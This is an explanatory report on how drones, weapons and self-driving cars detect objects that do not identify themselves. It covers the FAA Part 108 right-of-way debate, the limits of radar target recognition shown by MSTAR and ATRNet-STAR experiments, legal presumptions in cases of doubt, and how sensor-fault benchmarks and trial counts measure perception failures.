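The proposal gives many pilots a duty they may be unable to perform. AOPA cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled the probability that pilots flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports would spot small drones. It was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones like those hobbyists fly. These results are plausible because a drone 1.5 metres across looks about a third as wide as the full Moon from 500 metres away, and an aircraft flying at 60 metres per second covers that distance in about eight seconds.

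Electronic signals would give the pilot little help in detecting drones. Part 108 drones would not be allowed to transmit ADS-B Out, because the FAA fears that so many transmitters would overload the frequencies. They would broadcast Remote ID, but it is meant to help people on the ground, such as police, identify drones. One researcher told GAO that some Remote ID beacons that meet the standard reach only a fraction as far as others.

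Balloons have a further problem because they can't turn. Their pilots told the FAA that they cannot manoeuvre as quickly as a drone, which can stop in mid-air. In 2022 an advisory committee proposed that crewed aircraft without transmitters should yield to drones. FAA officials later told GAO that this overlooked the limited ability of some of these aircraft to give way. The 2025 proposal nevertheless kept the committee's main idea.

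A pilot could keep right of way by carrying a cheap portable transmitter, which the FAA plans to define in new requirements. The FAA had earlier written standards for a similar device, the Traffic Awareness Beacon System, but no manufacturer had produced it by the time of GAO's review, partly because of the cost.

Portable devices may also be less reliable than installed ones. In 2024 tests, their signal weakened depending on where the device sat in the cockpit, which way it faced and how the aircraft was built, and these losses compounded. If each factor halved the power, an eighth would remain, and the range in open air would fall to about 35% of its original value.

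A second weakness AOPA found is that the proposal doesn't explicitly require drones to carry a receiver. An operator could instead relay data from the FAA's ground stations to the drone, but the proposed devices would transmit only to other aircraft, not to those stations. A balloonist with a working device would have right of way, but the drone might never receive the signal.

### Who should carry the equipment?

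Amazon, which already flies drones with onboard detection, wants the FAA to require it more widely. In March 2026 its Prime Air unit left the Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group, over what it called an "irreconcilable disagreement", according to Flying Magazine. The alliance instead wants crewed aircraft to broadcast their position at low altitude.

Amazon's Prime Air said its system had prevented two potential mid-air collisions, one with a helicopter that was not broadcasting ADS-B as required, according to The Star's *Amazon unit withdraws from drone trade group, raises safety concerns* (2026). If Amazon's account is right, this is good evidence against relying on broadcasts alone, because a rule already required the helicopter to transmit. Amazon also has a commercial interest, since requiring drones to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting would cost its competitors more than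 Amazon. Ambrose notes in *Rulemaking Watch* that support for the requirement was strongest among large companies that already use such detection systems.

Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, opposes a general requirement. It argues that the equipment would add weight and complexity that the safety benefit would not justify in every type of operation. It supports giving drones right of way over non-broadcasting aircraft below 400 feet.

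Wing has a point about weight, because a heavier drone does more damage in a collision. But a sensor that just met ASTM's limit would cut near collisions to 30% of the number without it. If actual collisions fell in proportion, the extra weight would have to make each one more than three times as harmful to cancel the benefit. That is unlikely for a small camera but could matter for heavier equipment on a very light drone.

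Wing's *A rule for the future* also cites more than 600,000 deliveries worldwide and 110,000 in the United States in 90 days. Those totals are too small to measure the risk of something as rare as a collision. Even with no collisions in 600,000 deliveries, the true rate could be as high as one in 200,000 (the upper 95% confidence limit), or about two a year at Wing's US pace.

AOPA wants drones to detect every crewed aircraft in all airspace. It argues that right of way has long depended on manoeuvrability, and that drone operators, as newcomers, should pay for the equipment their drones need. It supports portable transmitters as an additional safeguard and wants the government to subsidise them. It would let drones keep right of way in a few cases, such as when hovering to inspect a structure.

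The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, strongly objects to shifting responsibility for avoiding collisions from drone operators to pilots. It also warned that new cockpit alerts could distract pilots or give them a false sense of security, leading them to look outside less. This concern is reasonable for pilots who assume that no alert means no aircraft nearby.

The strongest argument for Amazon's and AOPA's position is that some aircraft will always fly without broadcasting their position. Requiring every crewed aircraft to broadcast would reduce their number, but some transmitters would still break, police would switch theirs off and some pilots would ignore the rule. Wing's argument is most convincing where a drone stays very low over terrain where crewed aircraft rarely fly, although AOPA disputes how rare such flights are.

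### The final rule, and Europe

The FAA reopened public comments on these questions for two weeks in January 2026. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments it counted in the first round discussed right of way. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July, but the text was not public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

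Ambrose expected the rule to reaffirm crewed aircraft's right of way, at least in busy low-altitude airspace. But the transport department's chief of staff called the public version "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. If he meant the right-of-way provisions too, the FAA has made few concessions to pilots.

The FAA wants all aircraft and drones to share their positions electronically, with the first systems working by about 2035. GAO found that the agency had not set out who would do what or the technical milestones. It recommended that the FAA do both, and the Department of Transportation agreed. For years, any final rule will therefore have to account for aircraft that nobody can detect electronically.

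European rules put part of the burden on crewed aircraft. Since January 2023, those flying in designated drone zones, known as U-space, have had to make themselves electronically visible unless air traffic control is handling them. SORA, Europe's method for assessing drone flights, also rates the risk of meeting another aircraft separately from the risk to people below, as Pearl and Badgi want. As the risk of an encounter rises, the maximum allowed risk ratio falls from 0.66 to 0.33 and then to 0.1.

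### The crane in Arizona

Drones must also avoid obstacles on the ground that transmit nothing. On 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. The crane was about two miles from the drones' base. Each drone weighed more than 50 pounds (23 kg), and debris fell into two car parks, but nobody was hurt.

Amazon had advertised the MK30's "best-in-class perception system". After an internal review, it said that neither the drones nor their supporting technology had been at fault. It resumed deliveries two days later and added visual inspections of the landscape for moving obstacles such as cranes, AOPA reported.

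If nothing malfunctioned, the system failed to avoid a crane while working as designed. That would be more worrying than a broken sensor, because every MK30 would share the weakness. The new inspections suggest that Amazon's operation depended partly on knowing in advance where obstacles were. A crane boom is hard to avoid because it is thin and can swing into a route that was clear that morning. The first crash didn't stop the second drone from flying into the same crane. The accident doesn't show how well the drones detect aircraft, which are a different shape and usually have open sky behind them.

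## How do military autonomous systems classify objects that do not identify themselves?

A weapon system has to establish what an object is before anyone can justify firing at it. If the object sends no identification signal, the system measures physical features, such as the flicker of a jet engine or the outline of a vehicle, and compares them with examples of known types. This works very well when the object appears much as it did in the examples, but much less well in a new place or from a new angle. Even a correct match shows only the type of object, not which side the object belongs to.

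### Engines, outlines and wingbeats

Early radar operators noticed that propellers changed the frequency of an aircraft's echo in a characteristic way, and jet engines do the same. According to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, engine intakes reflect radar strongly, and the spinning blades slightly shift the frequency of some of the reflected energy. For example, if a small fan has 30 blades and turns 150 times a second, 4,500 blades pass a fixed point every second, which leaves a regular pattern in the echo. For a large fan with 36 blades that turns 50 times a second, the figure is only 1,800.

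Fighters have small, fast fans and transports have large, slow ones, so engine modulation should at least separate these two groups. The crew of the USS Vincennes confused them in 1988, when they mistook an airliner for a fighter. But the method identifies only the engine. The Boeing 757 airliner and the military C-17 transport use the same engine, and F-16s have flown with two different ones. The radar also needs a suitable view of the engine, which it can lose when the aircraft turns.

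A range profile shows where an object's reflecting parts lie along the radar's line of sight. A radar using a simple pulse can separate two parts only if they are more than half the pulse's length apart. For a conventional one-microsecond pulse, that is 150 metres. A 5-nanosecond pulse reduces the limit to 75 centimetres, so a 15-metre fighter flying towards the radar spreads over about 20 cells of that length.

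An aircraft's profile from the side differs from its profile head-on, so engineers need a catalogue of each aircraft from every direction. Storing one profile for every 5 degrees around an aircraft, at seven viewing heights, would require 504 profiles per type. Some types also look alike from certain directions. A trade journal that OTA quoted said the Soviet Su-27 resembled the American F-14 from the front or rear.

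Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes a two-dimensional image by moving past the scene and combining echoes from many points along its path, which gives it the sharpness of a much longer antenna. It works at night and through cloud, and its images can be used to distinguish types of ground vehicle. However, the images are noisy and distorted, and *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) points out that only an experienced observer can pick out the subtle differences.

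A thermal camera shows a vehicle's outline and its warm parts, such as the engine, but in less detail as distance increases. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres at a range of 1 km, a 7-metre tank is 70 pixels long at that range. At 5 km it is only 14 pixels long and may be hard to tell from a lorry. A vehicle that has stood unused all night can also be close to the temperature of its surroundings.

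Small drones and birds are often similar in size and speed, so their tracks alone may not distinguish them, but radar can do so by detecting the motion of rotors or wings. The frequency shift of an echo is twice the speed of the reflecting part towards or away from the radar, divided by the radar's wavelength. The tip of a 12-centimetre rotor blade that turns 100 times a second moves at about 75 metres per second. At a 3-centimetre wavelength, it can produce a shift of about 5,000 hertz, compared with about 330 hertz for a wingtip moving at 5 metres per second. This method works less well at long range, because small blades reflect little energy, and when a bird is soaring or a drone is gliding. It also does not show who owns the drone.

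Radios and radars also have characteristic frequencies and pulse patterns, which can identify an object while it is transmitting. According to OTA, the US armed services agreed that no single measurement would be enough to identify an enemy and that they would need to combine many.

### Near-perfect scores on MSTAR

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software makes such comparisons without a person. Researchers have tested radar ATR for about three decades on MSTAR, a public set of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory. It covers ten types of military vehicle, including the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the ZIL-131 truck. According to *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025), a radar on a Twin Otter aircraft recorded the vehicles at depression angles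 of 15, 17, 30 and 45 degrees below the horizontal.

In the standard test, a network trains on radar images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and then identifies vehicles in images taken from 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99% right. The task is easy partly because a two-degree change barely alters the image. For example, a vehicle 2.5 metres tall casts a radar shadow 8.2 metres long at 17 degrees and 9.3 metres long at 15. It is also easy because the test vehicles stand on the same ground as the training vehicles.

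MSTAR also has harder tests. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes one in which networks train on images taken at 17 degrees and are tested on images taken at 30, and another that uses different versions of the BMP-2 and T-72. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) reports that many algorithms have reached peak performance on changes of angle and version as well, but argues that results from such ideal recording conditions can't show that the problem is solved. The angle tests also cover only three or four vehicle types, so a network has fewer types to confuse.

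### Taking the vehicle out of the picture

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) removed the vehicle from MSTAR images by blanking out the middle of each one, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around the edge. A network trained on these images still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, when guessing would give 10%.

The ground must therefore differ in some way between the classes. Details of how the MSTAR team collected the images might explain the difference, but they are not public. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found that networks overfit to this background, and that the problem is normally hidden on MSTAR because its training and test images have matching backgrounds.

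Shaya repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene.

| Images | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The first two rows show that a network could score well from the background, but not that an ordinary network does so, because the vehicle alone was also enough for a high score. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, tests this more directly. When they removed the background from a trained classifier's test images, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. But the classifier's training data contained nothing like these images, so some of the fall may have occurred because the input was unfamiliar.

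The last row is better evidence. In new scenes, a network trained on vehicles alone did 8 points better than one trained on whole images. If the network trained on whole images had been ignoring the ground, removing the ground from the training images should have made little difference.

However, the background accounts for only part of the failure. Accuracy on whole images fell 74 points, from 96.8% in the training scenes to 22.8% in new ones, and removing the background recovered just 8 points. The background's true effect could be larger, because about two thirds of each "vehicle only" image was still ground. These images were squares 80 pixels wide, and a typical vehicle filled a box of 45 by 45. Shaya's experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining loss came from that ground and how much from changes in the vehicle's own echo.

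More radar data in training did not help. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 SAR images. It matched the other network's 99.1% on whole MSTAR images but scored 79.2% on the background alone, about 6 points higher than the other network. In new scenes it got 16.8% right. Its greater reliance on the background was therefore not visible in the ordinary benchmark score.

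### A new angle

Shaya then varied the depression angle while keeping 230 training images for each vehicle type. Networks trained at one angle classified 83% to 89% of images correctly when tested at that same angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. For tests at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0%, and training at 30 and 60 degrees gave 71.3%. Training at 15 and 30 degrees gave only 63.9%, because half of the images came from 15 degrees, which is too far from the test angle to be useful. The result might be different with many more images at every angle.

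The steepest views were the hardest, and the best result at 60 degrees was 41.6%. Shaya suggests that shadows, the brightest reflecting points and an effect called layover all change fastest at steep angles, though he did not test this. By simple geometry, layover does change faster at steep angles, but shadow length changes more slowly. Layover shifts the top of an object towards the radar, because the top is closer to the radar than the base is. For a vehicle 2.5 metres tall, the shift grows from 0.7 to 1.4 metres between 15 and 30 degrees, and from 2.5 to 4.3 metres between 45 and 60. The vehicle's shadow shrinks by 5 metres between 15 and 30 degrees, but by only about 1 metre between 45 and 60.

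These scores don't directly show how often a system would make dangerous mistakes. Thirteen of the 40 types are cars, and confusing one car with another counts as much in the test as confusing a car with a crane, though a military user may need only the broad group. But every image in Shaya's tests contained exactly one vehicle, and a real system must first find the vehicle.

### When the library has a gap

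A military reference library is unlikely to contain every vehicle from every angle. To imitate this, Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and the other 10 types at only one. He then tested it at the angle it had not seen for those 10.

| Gap between the angles | Correct when no type has images at the test angle | Correct when only these 10 lack them | Given one of the other 30 names |
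|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Filling in most of the library worsened the results for the vehicles still missing from it. According to Shaya, this happens because the network learns to associate the new angle with the 30 vehicle types it was trained on at that angle. At the 45-degree gap, about 98% of its wrong answers were one of those 30 types.

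A user would have trouble noticing when the network gave a vehicle from a missing type one of the 30 names, since it identified the 30 types correctly 68.6% of the time at that angle. If it examined 400 vehicles, ten of each type, it would give one of those names to about 90 of the 100 vehicles from the missing types. At most 300 other vehicles would also get one, so at least 23% of the vehicles given those names would belong to a missing type.

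Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, but he reports only the labels the network assigned, not its confidence scores. A reject option might have caught some of the errors. Vehicle types absent from the library are a harder case, because his networks could only assign one of their 40 classes and would have misidentified every such vehicle.

One proposed safeguard is easy to add because the system always knows the angle of its own radar. The system compares that angle with the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate, and passes the case to an analyst if the gap is large. This check doesn't depend on the network's confidence, which makes it more trustworthy than a reject threshold alone. It can't flag a vehicle type that is missing from the library, because the system would check the angles for the wrong vehicle.

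### Target recognition on drones in Ukraine

Onboard recognition is already routine in the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande. Ukrainian drones combine it with navigation software. But a typical strike by one small drone on either side still involves three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack.

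Bondar and Mande dismiss much of what the industry says about autonomy as "marketing noise". They write that nobody has fielded a drone that can plan its route, find a target and choose how to strike it entirely on its own. They say Russia's V2U comes closest, but they also call it fully autonomous and say Russia is already fielding such systems, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody has. Their account shows that onboard recognition is common, but they give no error rates for any drone, so it doesn't show whether that recognition is accurate.

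Even an accurate classifier would leave a serious risk of friendly fire. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks and BMP-2s, two of the ten types in MSTAR, so correctly identifying a T-72 does not establish which side it belongs to. The crew needs other evidence, such as markings, the vehicle's position or a message from its unit.

Ukraine uses software, rather than a transponder on each drone, to supply some of the evidence for classifying objects. Its battlefield management system, Delta, started in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. Developers later added identification friend or foe (IFF) and a function that keeps friendly drones out of each other's way. Delta combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians. A shared map suits an army that uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, because an IFF set would add weight and cost to each drone and would need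 its own secret codes.

Onboard recognition is most valuable when a drone loses its radio link to its operator, because it lets the drone continue. But the drone also loses access to the latest map, so it has only old information about where friendly troops are.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. That may be a good sign, since a team has to look for risks to find them. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after it entered service. This is more worrying, because a classifier that performs well in its training scenes and badly elsewhere may not show the problem until it is in service. Ten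 projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these answers are.

### Uncrewed boats and ground vehicles

Bondar and Mande say that ground robots and uncrewed boats also depend on a continuous link to an operator, who steers them and identifies targets. Without the operator, the vehicle has to recognise obstacles as well as enemies, and most obstacles transmit nothing. An uncrewed boat may meet a floating log or a fishing boat too small to need AIS.

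Checking whether space is filled works less well off-road than on a road. A military vehicle that treated every filled space as an obstacle would stop at tall grass it could drive through, and if it treated every empty space as clear, it would drive into a ditch it couldn't cross. Off-road software therefore needs some information about what it has detected, even if it doesn't need an exact label.

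The main US policy on autonomous weapons excludes unarmed platforms, whether or not they are autonomous, so it doesn't cover these failures in unarmed vehicles.

### Legal rules for cases of doubt

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, sets defaults for people and objects whose status is uncertain. Under Article 50, if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, an attacker must consider that person a civilian. Article 52 covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether one of them is contributing effectively to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

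The United States has not ratified the protocol. *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt*, an essay from West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that the presumption for people is also part of customary law, which can bind states outside the treaty. But it acknowledges that the rule's exact scope is unclear and that states don't apply it consistently.

Software with no unknown class can't apply either presumption, because it can't label an object as uncertain. A classifier with MSTAR's ten classes, all of them military vehicles, can only label a school bus as a military vehicle. Raising the confidence threshold won't reliably solve this, because the classifier may give that label as high a confidence score as another classifier gave when it mistook a shopping trolley for a cyclist.

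Article 52's presumption applies only to objects that are normally civilian, so a person or system must first recognise the object as civilian. If a classifier labels a bus as an army truck, the bus loses the rule's protection before any question of doubt comes up.

A weapon needs an "unknown" label for objects it can't identify, and it must hold fire on anything with that label. Uber's test car had a class for objects it couldn't label, but its software assumed that those objects would stand still. A weapon could similarly have an "unknown" class and still attack the objects in it.

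Rules of engagement can require positive identification of a target as hostile before a unit fires. OTA reported in 1993 that the US Air Force, which usually set the rules for Patriot in joint operations, wanted this standard. Patriot batteries could not make the identification alone and depended on higher headquarters for it. In a large battle, overloaded data networks could delay the identification, leaving a battery unable to fire until it arrived.

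### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The January 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The policy section requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. This default is useful when a weapon has strayed or taken too long. The rule doesn't mention a target's identity, but it would cover doubt about identity if the commander had made certainty about it one of the limits.

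Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exemptions include operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks, as long as they fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles, and not at people. This exemption makes sense for weapons that have only seconds to react, but it covers the kind of work Patriot and Aegis were doing when their crews shot down friendly aircraft, which is the area with the best-documented mistakes.

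Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive explains what an appropriate level of judgment is or who decides. The vagueness lets designers treat a missile defence system differently from a slow surveillance drone, but it also makes the requirement hard to fail.

The text may change soon, if it hasn't already. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. Bondar and Mande want the new version to cover command software that selects targets, as well as the weapons that strike them. That would be sensible, because one wrong label in a command system could send several weapons to the same place.

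### Can human approval supply the missing doubt?

The usual reply to these concerns is that software only suggests a label and a person applies the law. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. It also describes new US targeting doctrine, approved in April, that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Both accounts may be accurate, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine is about the future.

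Human approval can work even if the software has no unknown class, provided the person has time and evidence that doesn't come from the classifier. For example, a drone operator with a clear video may see at once that a supposed army truck is a school bus, or a commander may know that a friendly unit is on that road.

The argument that a person makes the final decision is much weaker when that person has little to go on besides the label. An operator who sees only "T-72" on a map has no reason to suspect that the software had to choose one of ten military types. Seeing the underlying image may not help, because few people can interpret a SAR image well enough to correct the software. The Patriot crews in 2003 also had the final decision, but the Army had trained them to trust the computer.

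Human approval also requires a working link and enough time to use it. If a drone attacks after losing contact, nobody can judge the target at the moment of the strike. Any approval must have come earlier, perhaps for an area or a type of vehicle, and the person who gave it could not have known that a bus would drive into view. The software must then apply the presumption, so it needs an "unknown" category and an instruction to hold fire on any object in that category.

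## How are these failures tested for and counted?

Before deployment, engineers can test whether a weapon holds fire on objects it can't identify, or whether a car still detects pedestrians after losing its lidar. They introduce such objects and faults and count the errors. The result depends heavily on which faults they include and how they classify the errors, and a single accuracy figure can hide the worst failures.

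### Counting errors for each sensor state

A confusion matrix is a table that compares each object's true class, shown in rows, with the software's output, shown in columns. An ordinary matrix covers only the classes the software knows, so it has no place for unknown objects or objects the software missed. Engineers can add rows for unknown objects and empty road, and columns for "unknown" and "not detected".

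The table below uses invented data for 10,000 objects. Cameras and lidar were both working for 9,500 of them, and the lidar had failed for the other 500.

| Sensors | True object | Labelled pedestrian | Labelled vehicle | Labelled unknown | Not detected | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Pedestrian (1,900) | 1,885 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 99.2% |
| Both | Vehicle (7,410) | 2 | 7,385 | 8 | 15 | 99.7% |
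| Both | Unknown object (190) | 10 | 25 | 130 | 25 | 68.4% |
| Both | Empty road | 6 | 9 | 40 | – | – |
| No lidar | Pedestrian (100) | 45 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 45.0% |
| No lidar | Vehicle (390) | 7 | 253 | 20 | 110 | 64.9% |
| No lidar | Unknown object (10) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 20.0% |
| No lidar | Empty road | 4 | 6 | 15 | – | – |

The software was right about 9,700 of the 10,000 objects, or 97%. It was right 98.9% of the time with both sensors and only 60% of the time without lidar, but the lidar was down for just one object in 20, so those cases lower the average by only about two points. They matter much more for safety, because 40 of the 48 pedestrians the software missed were among the 100 it encountered without lidar.

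The overall figure also depends on how often the lidar failed during the test. If it had failed for 1% of the objects instead of 5%, the same software would have scored 98.6%.

The table's rows for empty road count false alarms. The accuracy figure excludes them because nobody can count all the empty places where the software correctly reported nothing. The test without lidar included only ten unknown objects, which is too few for a precise estimate. The software recognised two of them, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

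Published averages can hide large differences in how detectors handle a particular fault. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summarises a detector by its mean resistance ability, which is its score on corrupted data divided by its score on clean data, averaged over every type and severity of fault. Essl and colleagues calculated this for three detectors, using five of the benchmark's ten fault types. On average, BEVFusion kept 74.9% of its score, UniBEV 76.6% and SB-BEVFusion 76.8%, which makes them look almost equally robust. But the average didn't include the complete loss of lidar, where BEVFusion kept 15% of its score, UniBEV 62% and SB-BEVFusion 35%.

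### Where engineers inject faults

The cheapest way to inject faults is to damage recorded data and replay it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) took dirt patterns from a dataset of soiled camera lenses and blurred the matching parts of nuScenes images. They also deleted lidar points at random. They simulated the faults because nuScenes contains too little severe fog, rain or dirt for a controlled test. Replay lets researchers run the same frame clean and damaged, so any difference in the output comes from the fault. However, the recorded car follows its original path whether or not the software detects a pedestrian, so replay can't show whether a missed detection would have led to a crash.

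Detection accuracy depends on the pattern of the damage as well as the amount. Heavy random loss of lidar points cut BEVFusion's mAP from 68.5 to 50.1. In tests by Park and colleagues, the mAP of another detector, CMT, fell from 70.3 to 59.5 when the lidar lost three quarters of its beams, but to 43.9 when it lost a continuous two thirds of its 360-degree view. Losing beams or random points leaves fewer points on every object, but often enough to detect it, whereas a blocked sector removes all the points from some objects.

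A simulator lets the car react, so a missed pedestrian can lead to a simulated collision. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes several simulation tools. AVFI works within the CARLA driving simulator and injects faults into sensor data, neural networks, and the car's hardware and software. DriveFI searches for the faults that do the most harm to safety. Its search finds dangerous weaknesses quickly, but it can't show how often they would cause a crash, because it picks the worst cases. The results of any simulated test also depend on how accurately the simulator imitates the sensors.

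To test whether the software notices a fault, engineers connect the car's real computer to real or simulated sensors on a test bench, then unplug a cable, cut the power or delay messages. Tests that replay recorded data often don't check this, because the researcher has already told the detector which sensor is missing, as SB-BEVFusion requires.

Track tests add real brakes, weather and dirt, but each run takes minutes, so engineers can do far fewer of them.

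### How three benchmarks create their faults

Three benchmarks add faults to nuScenes drives, and other researchers have reused them: nuScenes-R, nuScenes-C and MultiCorrupt. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu and colleagues, 2022) introduced nuScenes-R, and *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduced nuScenes-C.

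| Benchmark | Size | Lidar faults | Camera faults | Timing faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes-R | 7 fault types | Narrower field of view, points missing from objects | Cameras removed, mud on the lens | One sensor's frames stuck half the time |
| nuScenes-C | 27 fault types, 5 severities | Missing or noisy points, interference from other lidars | Image noise, motion blur | One sensor repeats its previous frame |
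| MultiCorrupt | 10 fault types, 3 severities | As few as 4 of 32 beams, up to 90% of points removed | Images too dark or too bright, frames dropped | Up to 60% of frames frozen |

Some of these faults are quite realistic. To imitate a dirty lens, Yu and colleagues sprayed mud on transparent film, photographed it against a white background and pasted the spots into the camera images. Dong and colleagues found that detectors' results in their synthetic weather were consistent with those in real bad weather.

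The choice of faults to test can change the conclusion. Dong and colleagues found that detectors combining cameras and lidar resisted corruption better than those with one type of sensor, but Yu and colleagues found that such detectors tend to fail once something disrupts the lidar. The results probably differ partly because none of the seven lidar sensor faults in nuScenes-C removes all the lidar data, while Yu and colleagues' list of real faults includes a damaged lidar that supplies no points.

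Test results also depend on how severely a sensor fails. In tests by Park and colleagues, MoME's mAP was 71.2 with all 32 lidar beams, 55.0 with four and 30.5 with one. It was 42.5 with no lidar, so MoME did worse with one beam than with none. A test that only switches the lidar on or off would miss this worst case, and so would MultiCorrupt, whose harshest setting leaves four beams.

### What the benchmarks leave out

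The benchmarks include some intermittent faults and some that affect several sensors. MultiCorrupt drops camera frames at random, and both it and nuScenes-C apply fog and snow to cameras and lidar together. But they don't simulate the failure of a power supply, clock or computer that several sensors share. MultiCorrupt drops each camera's frames independently, so even at the harshest setting, where each camera loses 60% of its frames, all six go blank together only about 5% of the time (0.6⁶). A failed power supply could black out all six at once and keep them dark.

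Long faults are also missing from these tests. Yu and colleagues write that in rare cases a sensor's data can stick for over a minute, but a nuScenes drive lasts only 20 seconds. In MultiCorrupt, if each frame has an independent 60% chance of freezing and there are two frames a second, any given five-second stretch has about a 0.6% chance of being completely frozen.

All three benchmarks simulate timing errors by repeating old frames, which doesn't reproduce a clock that has drifted. With a drifting clock, every image is new but has the wrong timestamp, so a check for repeated frames would miss the error. If a car is approaching an object at 30 metres per second, an error of 50 milliseconds puts the object 1.5 metres out of place.

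The benchmarks score detectors only on familiar classes. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a real car can encounter bad weather and an uncommon object at the same time, a combination their tests don't cover.

Possenti and colleagues' toolkit fills some of these gaps. It has 94 routines that simulate faults in cameras, lidar and radar. It can apply them in bursts that last many frames, and it includes combinations such as a misaligned sensor in fog. It labels every frame with the fault's type and severity, so engineers can check whether a car's monitoring software detected the fault. But the routines imitate the symptoms of faults in the data without breaking any hardware, and the researchers illustrate them with example images instead of measuring how well detectors perform.

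Testing one sensor at a time is still common. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark that covers several fields besides driving, disturbs one sensor at a time and leaves linked failures to later versions.

### Simulated aircraft and dummy pedestrians

To estimate a drone's risk ratio, engineers draw thousands of pairs of flight paths from a model of local air traffic, simulate each pair with and without the avoidance system, and count the near collisions. To test how the system handles aircraft that don't broadcast, they remove the other aircraft's signal so that the drone has to rely on its camera or radar.

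Simulating many encounters keeps the statistical error small. If 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision without the system and 300 of them still do with it, the risk ratio is 0.30, give or take about 0.03. Modeling errors can be much larger. A simulated camera that detects gliders at twice the real distance will make the system look safer than it is. A traffic model based on broadcast positions will contain few of the aircraft that don't broadcast.

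Track tests use real sensors instead of simulated ones. A moving platform pulls a soft dummy across the car's path, and the crew can cover or unplug the lidar during the run. But the tests use only a few familiar types of dummy, so a car that stops for a standard pedestrian dummy may still miss a person carrying a ladder.

Track tests can also measure needless braking. The 2024 US rule on automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars includes tests in which the car must not brake hard as it drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars.

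### How many trials are enough?

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n when p is small

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. This number is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, divided by that rate. If the system fails once, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total.

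A developer who wants the same assurance for each sensor state needs 30,000 trials in each. If the lidar is down for 5% of the objects a car meets, the car must meet 600,000 objects to collect 30,000 trials without lidar. Fault injection is much faster because engineers can switch the lidar off whenever they like.

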